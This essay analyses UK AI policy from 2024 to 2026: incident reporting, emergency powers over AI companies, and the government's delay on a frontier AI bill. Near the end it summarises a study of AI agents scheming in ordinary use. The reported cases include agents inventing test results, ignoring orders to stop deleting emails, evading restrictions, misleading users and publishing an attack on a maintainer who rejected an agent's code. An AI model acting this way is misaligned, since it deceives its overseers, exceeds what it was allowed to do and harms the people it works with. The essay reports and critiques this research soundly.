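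The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, responded to the same worries on 30 November by calling for an international agreement under which developers would be open about risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He hopes to conclude it as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. At home he promised to pass the cyber security bill and pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of public services, but he did not promise a frontier AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) described the order of priority as an international agreement first and dedicated domestic legislation afterwards.

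The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was blunter on 6 December. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that he rejected a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI and said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. For now, that amounts to abandoning the manifesto promise.

### Delay, a narrow bill or wider protection

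Reynolds mainly argued that if Britain imposed legal duties that other countries did not, it might lose access to the most advanced models and then have nobody to apply its rules to. He also argued that passing a law would not remove the risks, as Corbett (2026) reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. According to Constantin, officials have a narrower fear that the institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created.

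The officials' concern deserves to be taken seriously. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. It did this with companies' cooperation, and a company that expects a regulator to use its test results against it may hand over less. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri also think this arrangement has been under threat because it depends on goodwill. Avoiding legislation does not secure the institute's access if companies can withdraw it whenever they like.

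Byrne answers Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A company that refused testing would then have to give up its British customers, though perhaps that loss would not change its decision if it earned most of its money elsewhere. The European Union has imposed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, which provides a partial test of Byrne's argument. But the EU is a much bigger market than Britain, so companies might accept rules there that they would reject in Britain.

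Neither side has a good answer for models that anyone can download. The committee pointed out that firms in the United States and China build most of the leading models and Chinese developers increasingly release theirs openly. British law can bind a business that uses such a model, but it can't recall the model or make its developer test it before release. Reynolds is right that this needs international agreement. It is less clear why Britain should do without domestic powers over the companies it can reach during negotiations, especially as Burnham wants other countries to accept incident reporting and outside checks.

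The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s legislative strategy for AI right* proposes a middle course, a bill limited to frontier safety. Parliament would set the principles and leave most technical details, such as which models the law covers and what companies must report, to expert authorities who could update them. The bill would build on promises companies had already made and try to fit with rules elsewhere. This approach answers the old complaint that AI changes too fast for legislation, and it is compatible with CLTR's preference for introducing rules in stages. The drawback is that MPs would vote for the law without deciding its most important number, the threshold at which it applies.

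In the Ada Lovelace Institute's view, such a bill would leave out most of the people AI already affects. In its 2023 report on regulation, the institute found that large parts of the economy, including recruitment, had no regulator or were only partly regulated, and suggested an ombudsman to help people harmed by AI. A duty on a few frontier companies would not help a job applicant rejected by faulty software unless the fault lay in one of those companies' models. Byrne's committee took a similar view, and proposed digital rights and better means of redress alongside its measures on frontier AI.

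A wider law would take longer to write and would attract more opponents, including the business groups that resisted even a modest duty on regulators in 2023. This is the best argument for starting with frontier AI, where the possible harm is greatest and the companies are few. The argument was stronger in 2024, when a narrow bill looked like the quick option, but more than two years later the government has passed neither a narrow law nor a wider one.

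## Incident reporting and emergency powers, 2024 to 2026

CLTR's 2023 proposals were mostly about what government should know before a company releases a model. From 2024 it also worked on how officials would find out after release that an AI system had done harm, and what they could do in an emergency. Tommy Shaffer Shane, later CLTR's director of AI policy, wrote the two main reports. Dannreuther did not co-write either. She was still a director of CLTR when it published his report on incident reporting, shortly before the general election of July 2024, but she no longer was when his report on emergency powers came out in September 2025.

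### What DSIT could not see

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction or misuse causes or could have caused harm. In *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane found that DSIT had no central, up-to-date picture of such events. Some regulators would receive reports in their own fields, but he thought these reports would probably miss the new kinds of harm that frontier AI could cause, so ministers would learn of them from the news.

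He was worried about four kinds of incident. Failures in a foundation model, such as bias or an agent pursuing the wrong goal, could do widespread harm. Government's own AI tools could wrongly remove someone's benefits or misjudge a student's exam. Misuse, such as a disinformation campaign or work on a biological weapon, might need an urgent response. The fourth kind involved AI companions, tutors and therapists, which people trust deeply and tell a great deal about themselves. In 2023 an AI system encouraged a Belgian man to end his own life.

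These gaps follow from the white paper's reliance on existing regulators. The medicines regulator would expect reports of a faulty diagnostic tool because the tool is a medical device, but a chatbot that people happen to use as a therapist may not count as one.

Shaffer Shane wanted incident reports for three purposes. Government would use them to learn how AI was causing harm in practice and correct its regulation. Officials would use them to coordinate the response to a major incident and then investigate its cause. The AI Safety Institute and DSIT's central function would get early warning of larger harms. Unlike CLTR's information-sharing pilot of 2023, which would have covered a model's capabilities, the reports would cover what it had done.

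His recommendations to DSIT were modest, and none would oblige a private company to report anything. He suggested that government start by reporting incidents in its own use of AI, perhaps by expanding the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish descriptions of their algorithmic tools. He also recommended that DSIT ask regulators and experts where the most worrying gaps were, and build a team to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database.

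### Ten thousand incidents

Shaffer Shane supported his case with a count of more than 10,000 safety incidents that news outlets had recorded in deployed AI systems since 2014. The count comes from an OECD database, according to Digital Watch's *CLTR urges UK government to create formal system for managing AI misuse*. The examples include a deepfake of Keir Starmer and inaccurate pictures of Second World War soldiers by Google's Gemini model, so the definition of a safety incident is broad.

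The figure of 10,000 is a better argument for collecting proper reports than a measure of the problem, because it is a count of news reports. Such a count can show that AI goes wrong in many different ways, but not how often, because nobody knows how many times people used the systems without trouble. A rising count may only mean that more journalists are writing about AI. It also leaves out quiet failures. Someone who loses a benefit may never learn that software was involved, and a newspaper is unlikely to find out either. Shaffer Shane himself later made a similar criticism in a 2026 paper, where he and two colleagues warned that databases built on news favour novel, emotive stories with measurable harm.

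### Lessons from aviation and medicine

Authorities already collect and investigate incidents in aviation and medicine, and Shaffer Shane wanted the same for AI. Digital Watch compares the central hub he wanted to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. Every airline flying the same aircraft can learn from one airline's accident. Similarly, thousands of businesses may depend on one foundation model and share its flaws.

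In other ways the comparison with aviation is weak. A plane crash is hard to miss, but a wrongly refused loan looks like any other refusal. Airlines are licensed and employ trained staff who know what to report, while almost any business can use AI. Crash investigators can usually recover a flight recorder and identify the part that broke. An AI investigator might have a full log of a conversation and still be unable to explain why the model answered as it did, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Aviation authorities can ground an aircraft, whereas DSIT had no such power over a model.

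Medicine is a closer comparison for AI incident reporting. Patients and doctors can use the Yellow Card scheme to tell the medicines regulator about a suspected reaction to a drug without proving that the drug caused it. One report means little, but a cluster is a reason to investigate. The regulator also knows roughly how many people take the drug, while the government has no similar estimate for most uses of AI.

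### A wrongly stopped benefit

Suppose the Department for Work and Pensions uses an AI tool to flag suspicious claims. The tool mistakes a woman's irregular wages for undeclared income, and officials stop her Universal Credit. She challenges the decision and wins two months later. Without a reporting system, the department might pay her what she is owed and close the case.

Under CLTR's proposal the department would also file an incident report, naming the tool and describing the error and the harm. The report would go to a government body, most naturally the new team in DSIT, and possibly to the public as well. The team would investigate whether other people with irregular wages had lost money, and whether the fault lay with the data, a recent update or staff who accepted the tool's warnings without looking at the claim.

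If the team found a pattern, the department could suspend the tool, review every similar case and change how staff use it. DSIT could warn councils that had bought software from the same supplier. This would cover the kind of case CLTR's 2023 recommendations had largely missed.

One difficulty is that the department would have to report its own mistake, perhaps publicly. Another is that it might not notice the mistake, because many people never appeal. Letting claimants and advice charities file reports would help with both. But a report would not restore anyone's income, so the woman would still need her appeal.

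### Choices in designing a system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) studies nine safety-critical industries and discusses when different design choices are more or less appropriate. These choices include whether a regulator should run the system and whether it should cover near misses.

A legal duty to report covers companies that would rather stay silent, but it needs a threshold, such as a death or a certain number of people affected, and incidents just below that threshold go unreported. A voluntary channel can capture those incidents if people trust it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining the two. A British version might require frontier developers and public bodies to report serious harm and invite everyone else to report what they see.

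Near misses are valuable because they reveal flaws without causing harm. If an AI agent tries to delete a hospital's records and a backup saves them, the flaw is the same as if the records had been lost. But chatbots make mistakes constantly, and a reporting system that treated each one as a near miss would soon be useless. It would make more sense to ask for cases where a safeguard failed or only the last one held.

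Anonymity is closely tied to who receives the reports. American pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them, instead of to the aviation regulator. People speak more freely on those terms. But NASA cannot order an airline to fix anything, and investigators cannot easily ask someone follow-up questions after removing their name from the report. For AI, a confidential channel would suit an engineer worried about an employer's model, but in an emergency officials need to know whom to call.

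Many incidents would go unreported under any of these designs. Yellow Card has the same problem but is still useful, because officials can spot a cluster without seeing every case. Careful companies would also look worse than careless ones because they would report more, which is a more awkward problem and a reason not to rank companies by their number of reports.

The cost of incident reporting depends mainly on how much DSIT investigates. Shaffer Shane called reporting by the public sector "low-hanging fruit", and a pilot database need not be expensive. But finding out why a tool failed takes specialists, and without them the database would mostly just record complaints.

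Businesses can reasonably object that AI incident reporting would duplicate existing requirements. A company whose AI system leaks customers' data may already have to tell the data protection regulator, its own sector's regulator and the customers. Shaffer Shane proposed consulting regulators before filling any gaps, and eventually having DSIT collect the reports regulators already receive. A common format would also help. The OECD has published one with 29 criteria, which countries can adapt to their own laws, according to Burges Salmon's *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting*. Small firms are unlikely to complete all 29 voluntarily, so most of the criteria should probably be optional.

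### Powers for an emergency

CLTR published Shaffer Shane's report on AI security incidents on 30 September 2025, according to *AI*, Longterm Wiki's copy of a CLTR page. He argued that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis, such as a terrorist attack or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and would have to rely on laws written 20 or 50 years ago for other purposes. He told TIME that officials who needed action within hours might pull levers and find they were "not really attached to anything".

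The report made 34 proposals, which CLTR hoped to see in the AI bill. They would let ministers in a crisis demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and officials would hold regular exercises. CLTR based the scheme on Britain's approach to biological security, with the aims of anticipating, preventing, preparing for and responding to threats. According to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary, CLTR also wanted a national AI security strategy.

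If criminals were using a commercial AI agent to attack several water companies at once, officials would first need to identify the model and the accounts involved. They could then order the developer to close those accounts or disable the feature the attackers were using. Cutting off all British users would be the last resort. At present, officials could request the same steps, but the company could delay or refuse.

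The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make very broad temporary regulations in an emergency. These could in principle cover an AI company, so the claim that government lacks powers needs some qualification. But no government has used that part of the act, and officials would have to draft the regulations during the attack. In January 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, said existing laws already gave powers to act on serious risks, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One of his examples was the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts. That would be little help against an attack already under way, especially if the attackers were using a model that no public body had bought.

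Judging by Gevao's summary, the main safeguard in CLTR's proposal is that the strongest powers are reserved for a crisis, so much depends on who decides that there is one. The 2004 act is a useful precedent because emergency regulations lapse after 30 days and Parliament must approve them within seven. An order to shut down an AI model would need limits at least as strict and a fast appeal process, since hospitals and businesses with no part in the attack might rely on the same model.

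Shaffer Shane presented preparedness as an alternative to EU-style regulation of models. He told TIME that it meant accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". The new scheme still expected companies to manage known risks, but it was a considerable retreat from 2023, when CLTR asked for mandatory standards for everyone who builds or uses a foundation model. The retreat may have been realistic, given American hostility to such rules. However, emergency powers over access cannot stop criminals from using a model they have already downloaded.

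Members of the House of Lords called for similar emergency powers in September 2026, including an AI "kill switch". In *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Kelly (2026) reported the objection that Britain also needed to rely less on foreign technology. This is a good point, because the more British services depend on a model, the more damage ministers would do by switching it off.

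Other critics fear that new powers would make companies slower to release models in Britain. Smith cites GovAI research finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no law on frontier AI, so most of its delays must have had another cause. The figures are weak evidence of how a power that ministers might never use would affect releases.

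### A fivefold rise in scheming?

In March 2026 CLTR released *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study of AI systems misbehaving in ordinary use. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals the developer or user did not intend. The researchers counted a wider class of "scheming-related" incidents, in which the system might only have been disobedient or only secretive. The government's AI Security Institute paid for the prototype.

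The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X, dated between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, that mentioned AI along with signs of trouble and included an image or a link to a chat. One language model discarded all but 183,420 of them. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9 on how good the evidence was, and 895 scored at least 5. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 698 incidents, with 65 in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many.

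Most of the incidents were small, with about three quarters receiving the lowest qualifying score and none receiving a 9. In the only case to score 8, the maintainer of a widely used programming library rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. Other agents invented test results or ignored orders to stop deleting emails. The researchers acknowledge that incompetence might explain some of the worst damage, such as deleted databases.

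Some of the rise could come from more reporting. Posts that passed the first filter, a rough measure of how much people were discussing scheming, grew 1.7-fold over the same period. Dividing the 4.9-fold rise in incidents by 1.7 leaves an increase of about 2.9-fold. This adjustment might be too large, since more incidents would themselves cause more discussion, or too small, since users may have become better at recording good evidence once they knew what to look for.

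Increased use could account for the remainder. Companies released several popular coding agents during those five months, and users have more to complain about with an agent that can delete files than with a chatbot. A threefold increase in agent use between the first and last months would explain the whole adjusted rise, even if each agent behaved exactly as before. The researchers say they don't know how much use grew. Common Dreams nevertheless reported that chatbots were disobeying commands nearly five times as often as in October, a claim about behaviour that the study cannot support.

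Bordoloi complained that the study relied on its language, rather than its data, to make its case. That is fair criticism of the word "scheming", because many of the cases were minor or ambiguous. It is less fair to the data, which do show that agents outside the laboratory sometimes evade restrictions and mislead their users.

AI companies could settle much of the argument, because they know how many sessions their agents run. They also see incidents that are never posted on X. For example, a search of public posts could easily have missed the hacking of Hugging Face, because it happened during an internal evaluation. Both points are reasons to require companies to report.

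### What government had adopted by December 2026

Ministers have moved furthest on cyber security. Amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in August 2026 would let them order companies in sectors such as energy, water and health to stop using a supplier's products. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reported that they could do this without naming the supplier publicly or sending it a copy of the order. This is close to the power to restrict access that CLTR proposed, but it applies to the customer rather than the AI company. It could therefore probably stop a water company from using a model it had downloaded, but not a criminal from running one on their own computer. The secrecy is harder to defend than the power itself, because a supplier would struggle to challenge an order it had not seen.

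*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that in September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. The government's position on incidents changed noticeably during the year. When asked in February about adding loss of control over AI to the National Risk Register, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said the government kept all the risks in the register under review, according to Parallel Parliament.

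By 12 October, ministers wanted the cyber bill and related rules to address dangers including loss of control. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised to look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were also working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. A week later, the government tabled an amendment intended to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Telecompaper reported in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, so companies do not yet know what they will have to report.

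The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and at the end of the month the Prime Minister was still promising to pass it. The bill protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities, but it would not help a claimant whose benefits stopped because of a faulty AI tool. Shaffer Shane had suggested in 2024 that government begin with its own mistakes, which it could have done without a new law.
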